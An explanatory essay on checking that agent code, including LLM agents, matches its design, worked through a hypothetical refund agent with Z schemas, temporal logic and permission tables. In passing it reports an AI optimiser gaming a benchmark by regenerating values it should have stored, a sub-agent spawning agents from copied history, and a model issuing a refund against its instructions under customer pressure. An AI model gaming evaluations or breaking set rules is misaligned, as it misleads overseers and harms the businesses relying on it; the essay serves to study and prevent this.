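# Checking that a software agent's code does what its designers intended

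## What can go wrong between an agent's design and its code

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, keeps some of it, and chooses its own next action in pursuit of a goal. Agents have run industrial equipment and monitored computer networks since the 1990s. Since about 2023, companies have also built them around large language models, and now let them answer customers, change records and move money. People design an agent, then they or others program it, and the program may not do what the design describes.

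The design, called the agent schema, specifies what the agent perceives, stores and pursues, and how it selects actions. The implementation is everything that determines what the running agent does, including its code, prompts, settings, any trained model, and the definitions of its tools (the functions it can call to read from or act on the outside world). A translation gap is any difference between the behaviour the schema describes and the behaviour the implementation produces.

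A checker can look for such a gap in the implementation itself or in traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run. For an agent driven by a language model, these events include the user's inputs, the model's decisions, tool calls and their results, confirmations, and reads from memory (Barke and Murali, 2026, *Agents as Software*). In one example from the paper, an agent handling a refund fetches the details of order 4821, checks the return policy, and then tries to pay out 127 before the goods have been shipped back. A monitoring program blocks the payment. A trace can reveal a fault in this way, but a trace without faults is only weak evidence about how the agent behaves in unrecorded runs.

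### The refund agent

A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to handle refunds for returned goods. The refund process has few enough steps to list in full.

| Step | What happens | Next step in the design | Next step in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A customer asks for a refund | LookUp | LookUp |
| LookUp | The agent fetches the order | ReturnReceived or Escalate | ReturnReceived or Escalate |
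| ReturnReceived | The agent establishes that the goods have come back | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Confirmed | The customer agrees to the refund | Refund | Refund |
| Refund | The agent calls the refund tool, which pays the money | End | End |
| Escalate | A person takes over | End | End or Refund |
| End | The run is over | none | none |

The agent must not issue a refund until the return has arrived and the customer has confirmed. These two conditions are guards, meaning requirements that must be met before the agent may take an action.

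The code has one fault, in the Escalate row. For that step, the main agent passes the case to a separate escalation agent in a handoff, the transfer of a task from one agent to another within the same system. The developers gave the escalation agent what it needs to bring in a person, but also the refund tool, perhaps by copying a list. A run can therefore go from Start to LookUp to Escalate to Refund without satisfying either guard.

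The rule holds on every other path. Someone who tries a hundred ordinary returns will see only correct refunds, and even the runs that reach Escalate will look fine as long as the escalation agent doesn't call the tool.

### Verification and validation

A specification is a written statement of required behaviour, precise enough to judge a run or a program against. Verification means checking whether the implementation meets the specification, for example by comparing the escalation agent's tool list with the refund rule. Validation means checking whether the specification describes what people need, for example by asking the shop's staff whether the refund rule is the right one.

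Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) warn in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* that usage varies. They work on simulations in which researchers program a population of artificial individuals and watch what it does, but they make much the same distinction. They add that a program can match its designers' intentions and still be unfit for its purpose, and that a program with errors can sometimes serve its purpose well enough.

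They also conclude that nobody can call code wrong without knowing what its author intended. A program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 contains no error if its author wanted that. Similarly, the extra refund tool in the shop's escalation agent is a fault only because of the written rule, since another company might want such a tool for goodwill payments. A checker who has the code without a specification can therefore find oddities but cannot verify anything.

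### Four stages and the errors between them

Developing and running a shop's software agent involves four stages: what the designers want, what they write down, what the programmers build, and what happens when the agent runs and handles a customer's money. Errors can arise between each stage and the next.

A written rule can leave out something its designers want. Suppose the shop would want a person to approve any very large refund, but nobody has thought to say so. The written rule mentions only the return and the confirmation, so the agent pays out a four-figure sum on its own. Comparing the code with the rule will never uncover this, because the code follows the rule. Galán and colleagues add that specifications often stay in people's heads, and that a description in ordinary language usually fits many formal versions, so the person who formalises it picks one.

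Some errors enter when the written design is turned into code. Including the refund tool in the escalation agent's list is one such error, because the rule was clear and the code breaks it. Galán and colleagues give the example of a programmer who means to loop through every simulated agent but writes a loop that reaches only some of them.

*From building to running.* Suppose the main agent checks the warehouse record before paying, but the warehouse system marks a parcel "received" when the courier scans it at the customer's door. The refund then goes out while the goods are still in a van. The programmers built what they intended, but they relied on a false assumption about another system. Galán and colleagues discuss at length a smaller case of the same problem, in which a developer assumes that arithmetic is exact. On a standard computer, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero.

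### The requirement gap and the model gap

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, supply names for two of these errors. Their subject is AI systems that write software, but the definitions fit any implementation, including one that is itself an agent. A developer, human or artificial, revises an implementation *P* until an evaluator *E*, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

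*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

The recorded requirements, *R*, are meant to capture *I*, what the people responsible actually want. The difference between *R* and *I* is the requirement gap, and the missing approval for large refunds is an example. The environment model, *M*, is the set of assumptions about the conditions in which *P* will run (not a language model), and it is meant to capture *W*, the real world. The difference between *M* and *W* is the model gap, as with the parcel that counts as received at the customer's door.

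The Escalate fault is what Krentsel and colleagues classify as an implementation defect, rather than either of these, because *P* violates *R* under conditions that *M* already covers. If the shop's tests miss the fault, they have an evaluation gap, in the paper's terms, and the repair is to fix the code, add a check that would have caught the fault, and rerun the evaluation. When *R* and *M* are held constant, a sound proof can close an evaluation gap completely, provided the proof system itself is correct.

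The two outer gaps can occur together. An AI optimiser told to speed up a key–value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request, reported a roughly sixfold gain. The optimised program no longer stored the values. It recreated them when asked, which worked because the benchmark generated them in a predictable way. No requirement said that the store must keep whatever its clients send (requirement gap), and real clients send values that nobody can predict (model gap). Adding the requirement or making the benchmark more realistic would each have fixed only one of the two gaps.

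Krentsel and colleagues hold that neither gap can generally be certified closed in an open, changing world. For the requirement gap, they argue that people can often judge a concrete case more readily than they can state the rule behind their judgement. People also learn what they want by watching the system work, as in the paper's example of the unapproved four-figure refund. Recording a verdict on every possible run in advance would take a complete description of the world, which would mean closing the model gap first. A stand-in trained on past verdicts does not help much, since it could match all of them and still get the next case wrong.

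Reasoning within *M* cannot settle the question of the model gap, because whether *M* leaves out something that matters depends on what lies outside *M*. A more detailed model has the same limitation. Testing the system in the real world gives better evidence, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test. The world also keeps changing, partly in response to the system.

They allow an exception for bounded cases. For example, an 8-bit adder must output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for every pair of inputs. *R* can specify this exactly, and *M* can list every pair. This closes both gaps for that property, but not for the circuit's timing or power consumption.

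This argument rests on the structure of the problem, and the incidents illustrate it. Certification is a high bar, and the argument leaves open how close a given property is to the adder example. The property "No call to the refund tool before a 'received' entry and a 'confirmed' entry" concerns the order of events inside the shop's own software, so it seems reasonable to ask for something near proof. Whether a "received" entry means the goods are back depends on couriers and warehouses, so the shop will have to keep checking that.

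Reported failures suggest that conditions outside the agent cause many of its failures. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, categorised 1,196 failure episodes from public issues and code changes on the software-sharing site GitHub, nearly all from before mid-2025. They attributed 51.7% to the agent's behaviour and 47.5% to external conditions. The largest single type, at 26.3%, was the failure of an external tool or programming interface. Not all of these are model gaps, since a designer may have foreseen an outage and handled it badly. The figures also don't measure how often failures occur, because some, such as a wrong refund that nobody notices, are never reported.

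In the same data, 77.3% of the episodes fall in the execution stage and very few in planning. These figures probably understate design errors, because the coders assigned a failure to the stage where the defect entered only if they had evidence of where that was. Otherwise they assigned it to the stage where it first showed, which is often execution for a hidden design error.

### Where an agent's decisions are stored

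Anyone comparing an implementation with its schema has to know where in the implementation the decisions are. In a BDI agent they have a definite place. The letters stand for beliefs, desires and intentions, terms that the approach takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. The programmer writes down the agent's initial beliefs, its goals (the desires it actively pursues) and a library of plans. An intention is a plan the agent has adopted. An interpreter then repeats a cycle, which for the refund agent might run like this:

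1. **Perceive.** A message arrives: the warehouse has the goods from a certain order.
2. **Update beliefs.** The agent adds "return received" to its beliefs about that order.
3. **Find applicable plans.** Each plan names an event that triggers it and a condition on the agent's beliefs. The plan "ask the customer to confirm" applies, because its trigger matches and the agent does not yet believe that the customer has confirmed.
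4. **Choose one.** If several plans apply, a selection function picks one, and it becomes an intention.
5. **Act.** The agent carries out the next step of an intention, here by sending the question. When the customer answers yes, a new cycle starts, and this time the refund plan applies.

In such an agent, the Escalate fault would be a plan that is triggered by escalation, includes a refund among its steps, and has neither guard in its condition. Someone could find it by reading the plan library carefully. In a large library, reading may not be enough, because plans can invoke other plans and the outcome can depend on which applicable plan the selection function returns.

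In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses some or all of the actions. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the tools. The model replies with text or a tool call, and the harness carries out any call, sends back the result and repeats the loop. According to *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), the model and harness together determine the order of steps while the agent runs, whereas a conventional program's possible paths are laid out beforehand. The study examines 255 bugs that appear only when a particular model behaviour combines with a particular way of handling it in the harness. In one, a sub-agent had a copy of the history of the agent that started it. The model treated this history as an instruction and called the tool for starting further agents. Someone who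 read only the harness code could easily have missed the problem.

Barke and Murali describe such an agent's program as scattered across prompts, tools, memory and orchestration code, which decides which component runs when. In the refund agent, the rule may sit in a prompt, the tool lists in a settings file, the handoff in orchestration code and the status of the return in a memory store. Pieces that look harmless on their own can fail in combination. In one of Barke and Murali's examples, a prompt tells an agent to issue refunds, but none of its tools can show whether the item has come back. The Escalate fault also arises from a combination, since the refund tool works properly and the escalation agent's prompt may too. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in LLM agents, has a category for prompts with missing parts or incorrect instructions, and another for model output that does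 not fit the format the next component expects.

Barke and Murali's essay is a research agenda and reports no experiments. They think most of what programmers know about analysing software still applies to agents. For example, an analysis could flag, before any run, that the agent can issue a refund too early. But they name three assumptions of ordinary program analysis that do not fully hold for agents.

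One assumption behind a check is that the program stays fixed between the check and the run. But an agent may revise its own memory, plans, instructions or generated code. If the escalation agent saves a note that damaged goods deserve an immediate refund, and reads it back the next day, the note becomes an unchecked part of the implementation.

Ordinary analysis also assumes that basic conditions have definite answers, as "the amount is greater than zero" does. But in an agent, a fallible model may judge some conditions, such as whether food is rotten (Barke and Murali's example) or whether a customer who writes "fine, whatever" has confirmed. The guard then depends on a judgement that could change from one day to the next, for reasons that are hard to determine from a language model.

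The remaining assumption is that a run has a single correct record. Barke and Murali imagine a rule that no resource may be acquired twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a resource and delegates the work on it to a sub-agent. One log may record the parent's release before the sub-agent begins, and another after it has finished. The first log satisfies the rule and the second violates it, although both describe the same run. The shop could have this problem too. If the refund goes out after the customer sends a confirmation but before the agent stores it, a log of the sending shows a proper refund, while a log of the storing shows a violation. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether sending or storing counts as the confirmation.

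## Write the intended behaviour in a form that can be checked

So far the shop's refund rule is written only in English, and a reader can't tell from it whether one confirmation may cover two orders, or what should happen when a customer confirms and then changes their mind. The shop can write the rule more exactly as a description of the agent's states, as a formula about the order of events, or as a list of permissions. Each form makes different mistakes visible, so an agent that moves money probably needs more than one.

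### States and operations in Z

Z is a specification language that uses set theory and first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists"). Its basic unit is the schema, a box with two parts. The upper part declares variables and their types, and the lower part relates and constrains them, as Luck and d'Inverno explain in *Formal Methods and Agent-Based Systems*. An agent schema, which shares the name only by coincidence, is a whole design and may take many of these boxes to write.

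For the shop, a state schema could be this small:

```
RefundState
    received, confirmed, refunded : ℙ ORDER
    ───────────────────────────────────────
    refunded ⊆ received ∩ confirmed
```

ℙ ORDER means "a set of orders", ∩ is the overlap of two sets, and ⊆ means "lies within". There are three sets of orders, and every refunded order must also belong to the other two sets. A condition like this, which must hold in every state, is called an invariant.

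An operation schema relates the state before an action to the state after it. A dash (′) after a variable's name denotes its value after the action, a question mark labels an input, and an exclamation mark would label an output. The line ΔRefundState includes the variables and invariant of RefundState twice, once for the state before the action and once for the state after it.

```
IssueRefund
    ΔRefundState
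    order? : ORDER
    ───────────────────────────────────────
    order? ∈ received ∩ confirmed
    refunded′ = refunded ∪ {order?}
    received′ = received
    confirmed′ = confirmed
```

The first condition is the guard. The writer could omit it, because adding an order that lacks a return or a confirmation would leave a state that breaks the invariant, but a written guard is easier to check. The writer should also state how to read the guard. On the usual reading of Z, an operation whose precondition fails may do anything, since the specification doesn't cover that case. On the blocking reading, which the shop needs, the operation cannot happen.

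We can now describe the Escalate fault exactly. When the escalation agent pays, it can add an order to *refunded* that is in neither of the other sets, and the resulting state violates RefundState. The schema also makes it easier to see that the English rule didn't cover a second payment for the same order. Adding an order to a set that already contains it changes nothing, so this state doesn't record the second payment. If the shop wants to rule out double payments, it has to add order? ∉ refunded to the guard.

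### From objects to autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Structuring a Z Specification to Provide a Formal Framework*, used such boxes to settle what the word "agent" means, because researchers were using it in incompatible ways. They start with an environment, which is a set of attributes (perceivable features of the world). An object is a collection of attributes together with the actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation, a desire or preference from which it can generate goals of its own. Each schema includes the previous one, so the step from object to agent takes only a declaration and a condition:

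```
Agent
    Object
    Goals : ℙ GOAL
    ───────────────────────────────────────
    Goals ≠ { }
```

These definitions are so broad that a cup is an agent while someone uses it to store coffee, because it then serves that person's goal. A factory robot is autonomous if it can replace its goal of fitting tyres with a new goal of recharging when its power runs low. The refund agent would be an agent but not autonomous, because the shop supplies its goals.

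For someone who checks code, the treatment of choice is more useful than the classification. The framework represents an agent's choice of action as a function:

AgentActions : ℙ GOAL → VIEW → ENVIRONMENT → ℙ ACTION

It takes the agent's goals, its view of the world and the actual environment, and returns the set of actions the agent performs. A condition in the same schema keeps this set within CapableOf, the actions available to the agent, whatever its goals and view are. If the refund action is missing from the escalation agent's CapableOf, no prompt or strange model output can make that agent issue a refund. A checker can therefore find the shop's fault by comparing the intended CapableOf with the tool list in the code.

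Including both the agent's view and the environment in a specification also helps, because a specification with only one of them can't express a difference between the two. For example, when a courier's scan at the customer's door marks a parcel as received, the agent's view includes the return but the environment doesn't.

The framework fits an LLM agent less well in one respect, because its function always gives the same output for the same input, while a language model that samples its replies may not. A writer could replace the function with a relation, which links one input to several permitted outputs, and keep the condition on CapableOf unchanged. The framework also deliberately leaves the agent's internal workings open, so the shop has to use schemas like RefundState to specify when a refund is proper.

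Luck and d'Inverno attribute to Nwana the sceptical view that the field risked "premature mathematization". The worry seems fair for requirements that nobody can yet state clearly, such as when a customer is upset enough to need a person. It applies less to the refund rule, because the formal version takes a dozen lines and writing it has already raised the question of double payment.

### Rules about the order of events

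Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. It suits agents whose traces a checker can read but whose internal state is hard to pin down. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, define its operators for the finite sequence of tool calls that an LLM agent makes. With positions numbered from 0, the ones that matter here are:

| Operator | True at position *i* when |
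|---|---|
| G *p* ("always") | *p* holds at *i* and at every later position |
| F *p* ("eventually") | *p* holds at *i* or at some later position |
| *p* U *q* ("until") | *q* holds at some position *j* from *i* onwards, and *p* holds at every position from *i* up to but not including *j* |
| *p* W *q* ("weak until") | *p* U *q* is true, or G *p* is true |

Let *received*, *confirmed* and *refund* be true at the positions where the run is at ReturnReceived, Confirmed and Refund. The refund rule is then

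(¬*refund* W *received*) ∧ (¬*refund* W *confirmed*),

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a reference page of ready-made formulas, has an equivalent form of weak until that some readers may find easier. The left half becomes F *refund* → (¬*refund* U *received*): if a refund ever happens, then none happens before the return.

| Trace | ¬*refund* W *received* | ¬*refund* W *confirmed* | Rule |
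|---|---|---|---|
| Start, LookUp, ReturnReceived, Confirmed, Refund, End | True: return at position 2, no refund at 0 or 1 | True: confirmation at position 3, no refund at 0, 1 or 2 | Holds |
| Start, LookUp, Escalate, Refund, End | False: refund at position 3, no return | False: refund at position 3, no confirmation | Violated |
| Start, LookUp, Escalate, End | True: no refund at all | True: no refund at all | Holds |

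The formula uses the weak operator because of the last trace. Plain "until" would require a return and a confirmation in every run, so a harmless escalation would count as a violation.

Specification languages for agents can hide this choice behind an ordinary word. Elkoussy and Perez's predicate Before(*t*₁, *t*₂) compares the first occurrences of two calls and is false if either never occurs. Before(*received*, *refund*) therefore fails on the harmless escalation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also defines a Before, but its version lists the later call first and imposes a requirement only when that call takes place. Anyone moving a rule between the two languages has to read the definitions, because the same word gives different results on the same run.

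The basic statements must be defined with the same care. In the refund formula, *received* has to mean that the event at the current position is the return. Elkoussy and Perez define a ready-made statement, Called(*t*), which is true if tool *t* appears anywhere in the trace. If Called statements replace *refund* and *received* in the formula, the left half is true at position 0 whenever the goods arrive at any point, even a week after the payment. The refund rule needs statements that depend on the position, which the language also lets users define.

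A run may involve several orders as well. As it stands, the formula would accept a return of order 1 as grounds for refunding order 2. The repair is to require, for every order *o*,

(¬*refund*(*o*) W *received*(*o*)) ∧ (¬*refund*(*o*) W *confirmed*(*o*)).

"Every order" has to refer to a definite set of orders. If the set contains only the orders the agent looked up, the check misses any refund for an order the agent never looked up. The orders that appear in refund calls are a better choice.

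Even the repaired formula depends only on whether a confirmation has occurred. If a customer confirms, then writes "actually, I'll keep it", and the agent pays anyway, the formula still holds. The Z version can prevent this with an operation for withdrawals that takes the order out of *confirmed*, because the guard on IssueRefund would then fail. But a later correction can make the Z version's invariant false even though the agent did nothing wrong given the information it had. This would happen if the warehouse discovered after the payment that it had scanned the wrong parcel, and removed the order from *received*. The shop would have to decide whether *received* means "the goods are here" or "the goods were here according to our records when we paid".

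An agent that never pays anyone satisfies the refund rule, because it is a safety rule, which only excludes something bad. The shop also needs a liveness rule, which requires something good to happen eventually. One example is G(*confirmed* → F *refund*), which means that every confirmation is eventually followed by a refund. *Specification Checking*, a set of slides on common formula patterns, calls this kind of rule a response, and contrasts it with precedence, in which some cause comes before each effect. The refund rule is a precedence rule. A checker can detect a violation of the refund rule as soon as an early refund occurs, but it can't detect a violation of the response rule until the run ends, because the refund might still come.

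Elkoussy and Perez encountered empty success in their experiments. They asked models where certain functions were in 16 software repositories, and required every identifier, file path or number in an answer to appear in the result of a tool call. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but most of the gain came from refusals. Similarly, a high pass rate for the refund rule could mean that the agent handles refunds properly or that it rarely issues any.

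*Rules that need more than the history of calls.* Kamath and colleagues tested agents on simulated retail tasks, in one of which a refund had to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for the money on a PayPal account and was told to insist. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tried to send it there, although the rule was in its instructions. The earlier calls in a run might not include the card used for the order, so a formula over calls alone may be unable to settle the matter. Their specification therefore includes a query to the order records:

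state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true || contains(payment, "gift_card")

Here "||" means "or". In the researchers' tests without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the formal rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Newer models may do better, but a rule in a prompt can only influence a model's choice, not limit it. When the researchers' software checked each proposed call against the rules, both models reached 100%. This shows that the enforcement worked on these tasks, but not that the rules were the right ones, because the researchers measured conformance against those same rules.

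Some requirements can only be stated by comparing runs. For example, saying that the contents of an untrusted web page don't affect the agent's output means comparing runs in which the page differs. Barke and Murali list this among properties that need a richer logic, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their logic cannot express such properties.

### Permissions that exclude everything else

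Both the invariant and the formula single out something bad and leave the rest open. A default-deny specification works the other way round. It lists what each agent may do, and nothing else is allowed. Barke and Murali call this a default-restrictive model. For the shop it might look like this:

| Agent | Permitted tools | Limits on the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Fetch order, check return, ask for confirmation, hand off, refund | Refund only the order in question, at most the price paid, to the original payment method |
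| Escalation agent | Fetch order, notify a person | Only the order in question |

A reviewer can now see the Escalate fault without running the agent, because the code contains a tool that isn't in the table. Many agents have no such table. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

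A popular shortcut, one of the rules that Barke and Murali collect from related work, is to let a sub-agent hold only capabilities that its parent holds when starting it. This rule would miss this fault because the shop's main agent properly has the refund tool, so an escalation agent with the same tool satisfies the rule. The shop has to list permissions for each agent by its job.

A list of tool names is often too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool send_money(recipient, amount). Listing the tool by name still lets the model supply any recipient. The paper's remedy is to record which arguments carry authority and set bounds on them. The limits in the table's last column serve the same purpose.

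*Agentao* (2026) describes permission as a function

*D* : *T* × *A* × Σ × *P* → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}.

The inputs are the proposed tool, its arguments, the current state of the run and the policy in force, and PROMPT means that the call needs confirmation. The state matters for the refund agent because the main agent must have the refund tool, so only a permission that depends on *received* and *confirmed* can stop it from paying too early, which a fixed list cannot do. *Agentao* also combines policy from several sources and prevents broader permissions from overriding certain restrictions. Without that protection, a general rule such as "customer-service agents may use customer-service tools" could quietly give the refund tool back to the escalation agent.

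Default-deny requires someone to think of every legitimate action in advance. If the shop forgets to let the escalation agent read the order, the person who takes over gets a case with no details. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* treats writing such policies as an unsolved part of access control, whether administrators write them by hand or software infers them from a user's request. *ToolFence* infers the policy with a separate call to a language model, which is given the user's request and the tool definitions but no untrusted content. This keeps an attacker's text out of the drafting, but a model still wrote the policy, so somebody has to check whether it matches what the user wanted.

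### Uses of a formal specification

In *Modular Multi-Agent Design*, a 2009 report from the University of Liverpool, Fisher, Dennis and Hepple assume that developers already have a formal specification of their agent. This is a logical formula, SPEC, that covers whichever aspects of the agent the developers care about, such as time, beliefs, goals or probabilities. SPEC must be satisfiable, meaning that some possible behaviour fits it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof that starts from an inconsistent specification is worthless.

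One use is proof about the design itself. If SPEC ⇒ φ is provable, then every behaviour that fits the specification has property φ, and nobody needs any code to find this out. For a system of several agents, the developers try to prove that the separate specifications, together with whatever the surroundings guarantee, imply the specification of the whole:

(SPEC_A ∧ SPEC_B ∧ SPEC_C ∧ Υ) ⇒ SPEC.

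The symbol Υ stands for what the surroundings contribute, such as a guarantee that every message eventually arrives. In the shop example, SPEC_A could be that the main agent refunds only after a return and a confirmation, SPEC_B that the escalation agent eventually notifies a person, and Υ that every handoff arrives. There are only two agents, so there is no SPEC_C, and SPEC is the refund rule. The proof fails because nothing in SPEC_B prevents the escalation agent from issuing a refund. Once the designers add "the escalation agent never refunds" and state that no other component can pay, the proof succeeds. The failed proof revealed a gap in the design, which a programmer might otherwise have filled by copying a tool list.

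Another use is the verification of code, including code from a third party whose development nobody observed. In the report's notation the aim is to establish

τ(CODE) ⊨ SPEC,

where τ translates the program into a mathematical model and ⊨ means that the model satisfies the formula. Model checking, the automatic examination of every state that a program or model can reach, is the most popular method the report mentions. Everything depends on τ, since an error in the translation would make the result true of some other program.

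Developers can also refine the specification into a more detailed one on the way to code, or run it directly, much as an interpreter runs a program. Running it directly saves the effort of generating a program, but a run may reach a point where no next step satisfies the specification. The report is a design proposal with small examples, and Fisher and colleagues call for larger case studies. Those studies are needed to judge whether a development team would find the effort worthwhile, but not to support the report's account of what follows logically from a specification.

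Every form of specification here describes an agent exactly, but only in the aspects it includes. A specification of time and goals, for example, does not directly imply anything about the agent's beliefs.

### Harmful acts that the vocabulary omits

Barke and Murali give an example in which a specification has only two kinds of event, reading an email and sending one. The rule is that after reading a message from ABC, the agent replies to ABC unless ABC is a no-reply address. An agent reads the message, leaks a password, and sends the reply. Because the specification has no event for the leak, the log records only the email being read and the reply being sent, and the agent passes the check.

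A different formula over the same two events would not help, because any such formula gives the same verdict on two runs that produce the same log. A specification's event vocabulary, the set of events it can mention, therefore limits what any check based on it can find.

The refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the escalation agent also has a tool for issuing goodwill vouchers, and it issues one for the full price of an order the customer never returned. The refund formula accepts the resulting log (Start, LookUp, Escalate, End), even though the shop has still given away the price of the order.

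Default-deny permissions reduce this danger. Barke and Murali point out that if the list permits only reading and replying, a system that enforces it can flag the password leak as outside the agent's capabilities, even if nobody thought of passwords. It would flag the voucher for the same reason. But the system must be able to detect the act. If the agent puts the password in the body of a permitted reply, every action it took is on the list, so the shop would need a rule about what replies can contain.

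### One run with two possible logs

A vocabulary can also include the right events and still leave open how to record them. In Barke and Murali's example of a parent agent that delegates work on a resource *r*, the two logs differ only in where the parent's release appears. It may come before the sub-agent starts:

acquire(parent, *r*), release(parent, *r*), acquire(sub, *r*), release(sub, *r*)

or after it finishes:

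acquire(parent, *r*), acquire(sub, *r*), release(sub, *r*), release(parent, *r*).

Only the second log breaks the rule, because it has two acquisitions without a release in between. The disagreement is over what "release" means when an agent lends out something it still nominally holds. Barke and Murali conclude that the mapping from real runs to logs should be a formal object in its own right. If α is that mapping, a checker in effect tests whether α(run) satisfies φ, not whether the run itself does, so anyone who changes α can change the verdict without changing the agent or the rule.

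For the shop, this means writing down which record counts as each event. The event *received* should be a call to the warehouse tool whose result is "received" for that order. A call alone shouldn't count, because the tool may answer that the parcel hasn't arrived. Kamath and colleagues take the same precaution in a rule about looking up customers' orders. The agent must have called the tool that identifies the customer, the result must not be an error, the customer must own the order, and the order must exist.

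*Refund* also needs a definition. The model may propose a refund that the harness blocks, the harness may send a call that the payment provider rejects, or the payment may go through. If a proposal counts, the agent breaks the rule even when the harness blocks the refund. If only a completed payment counts, a log that ends while the provider is still processing the payment will show no violation. For the rule the shop intends, it seems best to count a refund when the harness sends the call, because that is the last point at which the shop's own software can prevent the payment.

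### How much detail to include

One way to choose the level of detail is to collect pairs of runs where the shop's staff would accept one run but not the other. A refund to the customer's own card and a refund to a stranger's card both produce *received*, *confirmed*, *refund*. The staff would accept only the first, so the refund event needs to include a destination. If they would also treat a refund of 20 differently from a refund of 2,000, it needs to include an amount. "Yes please" and "go ahead" can share the event *confirmed* because the staff would treat them the same, but someone has to decide whether an ambiguous reply such as "fine, whatever" also counts.

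More detail isn't always better, because the harness has to record every extra field correctly, the mapping can get it wrong, and each new variable multiplies the states that a model checker may have to visit. Elkoussy and Perez note that subject experts would have to write the constraints in real deployments, and that their study didn't examine the errors these experts make. A short rule that the refund team can read and correct may protect the shop better than a complete one that only its author understands.

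The agent's structure affects the choice between states and events. Barke and Murali observe that state-based languages such as TLA+ have good tools and are a natural way to express resource limits and permissions. But they also describe a case where several sub-agents reorganise a body of code in different orders, which makes it hard to find one condition that holds at every intermediate point. In that case, it is easier to write a log of the changes with rules about their order. The refund agent is simple enough for either approach, and the shop could use the Z state for withdrawals and the formula for the order of steps.

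The shop can also add detail to its specification in stages. Luck and d'Inverno value Z partly because a writer can begin with an abstract description and add complexity in later schemas that include the earlier ones. For this to be safe, Fisher and colleagues say, the detailed specification must imply the abstract one (SPEC_B ⇒ SPEC_A). Anything the designers have proved about the abstract version then holds for the detailed one too. The shop can therefore start with the two guards and add the amount and the destination later without proving the refund rule again.

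## Turn the design into code and keep the two in step

The shop's developers can turn a written design into a program in several ways. They can add detail to the specification until it is nearly code, write the agent in a language with built-in support for beliefs, goals and plans, generate the code from a formal model, or ask a language model to build the agent from a description. Each route carries part of the design into the code and leaves the rest to a programmer, or to whoever wrote the software the programmer relies on, so a checker who knows the route knows where to look first.

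### Refining a specification step by step

In stepwise refinement, developers repeatedly replace an abstract description with a more detailed one until it is easy to program. In *Formal Agent Development*, d'Inverno and Luck start with the Agent schema, which describes an object with at least one goal, and add detail until they reach the plans of dMARS, a BDI system written in C++.

An intermediate schema, PlanAgent, gives the agent a library of plans without yet specifying what a plan contains. It separates active plans, which are candidates for achieving a current goal, from executable plans, which the agent has selected to carry out. It requires

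executableplans ⊆ activeplans ⊆ planlibrary.

The next step gives plans a structure, which may be a sequence, a partial order or a tree of alternatives. The last step fills in the six components of a dMARS plan. The shop's refund plan could look like this:

| Component | In the refund plan |
|---|---|
| Trigger event | The agent acquires the belief that the customer has confirmed |
| Context (optional), which must hold for the plan to start | The agent believes that the goods have come back |
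| Body, a tree of actions and subgoals | Call the refund tool |
| Maintenance condition, which must hold for the plan to continue | The agent still believes that the customer has confirmed |
| Internal actions after success | Add the belief "refunded" |
| Internal actions after failure | Add the belief "refund failed" |

The interpreter would also accept a plan that pays out on escalation without either guard, because the context is optional.

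Refinement preserves what the designers have proved if each description implies the one before it, and somebody has to check this at every step. For example, PlanAgent requires every active plan to serve a current goal, but in dMARS a new belief can trigger a plan without any goal, as in the table. The shop would have to state which goal the refund plan serves, or its detailed model would not satisfy the abstract one. In their description of dMARS, d'Inverno and Luck also give no rule for selecting one of several applicable plans.

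Luck, Griffiths and d'Inverno (1997), in *From Agent Theory to Agent Construction*, developed the same framework into a running program that simulates agents chasing and fleeing from each other on a surface without edges. The agent schema in the Z specification includes the object schema, and the agent class in the C++ program likewise inherits from the object class, so the hierarchy of the design is still visible in the code.

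The specification gives only the form of the functions for perception and action selection, so the programmers had to supply their content. They typically let an agent perceive everything within a certain radius and nothing beyond it. One example agent gave first priority to avoiding obstacles, then to fleeing, pursuing and wandering. The program also updates the agents in turn. If a pursuer moves before its prey perceives anything, the prey reacts to the pursuer's new position. It would react to the old position if all agents perceived before any moved. The paper's schemas don't specify which order is correct.

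Class inheritance isn't quite the same as schema inclusion either. Including a Z schema also includes its conditions, but a C++ class inherits variables and functions, and a condition such as Goals ≠ { } holds only if the code maintains it. Inheritance can also give a class functions it shouldn't have. If the shop's developers derived the escalation agent from the main agent's class to save work, the escalation agent would get the refund function too. Luck and colleagues call their suggestions for a general method tentative because they had only one case study.

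### AgentSpeak and its interpreter

Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak(L) in 1996 as a programming language for BDI agents. He abstracted it from the Procedural Reasoning System, an earlier version of dMARS. Its interpreter executes beliefs, goals and plans directly, so nobody has to translate them into classes and functions. In the notation of Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of the language, the refund plan takes one line:

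```
+confirmed(Order) : received(Order) <- refund(Order).
```

The plus sign marks a new belief, the condition follows the colon, and the steps follow the arrow. A reviewer can compare this line directly with the refund rule. But the line doesn't show how received(Order) gets into the agent's beliefs or what refund(Order) does when it runs.

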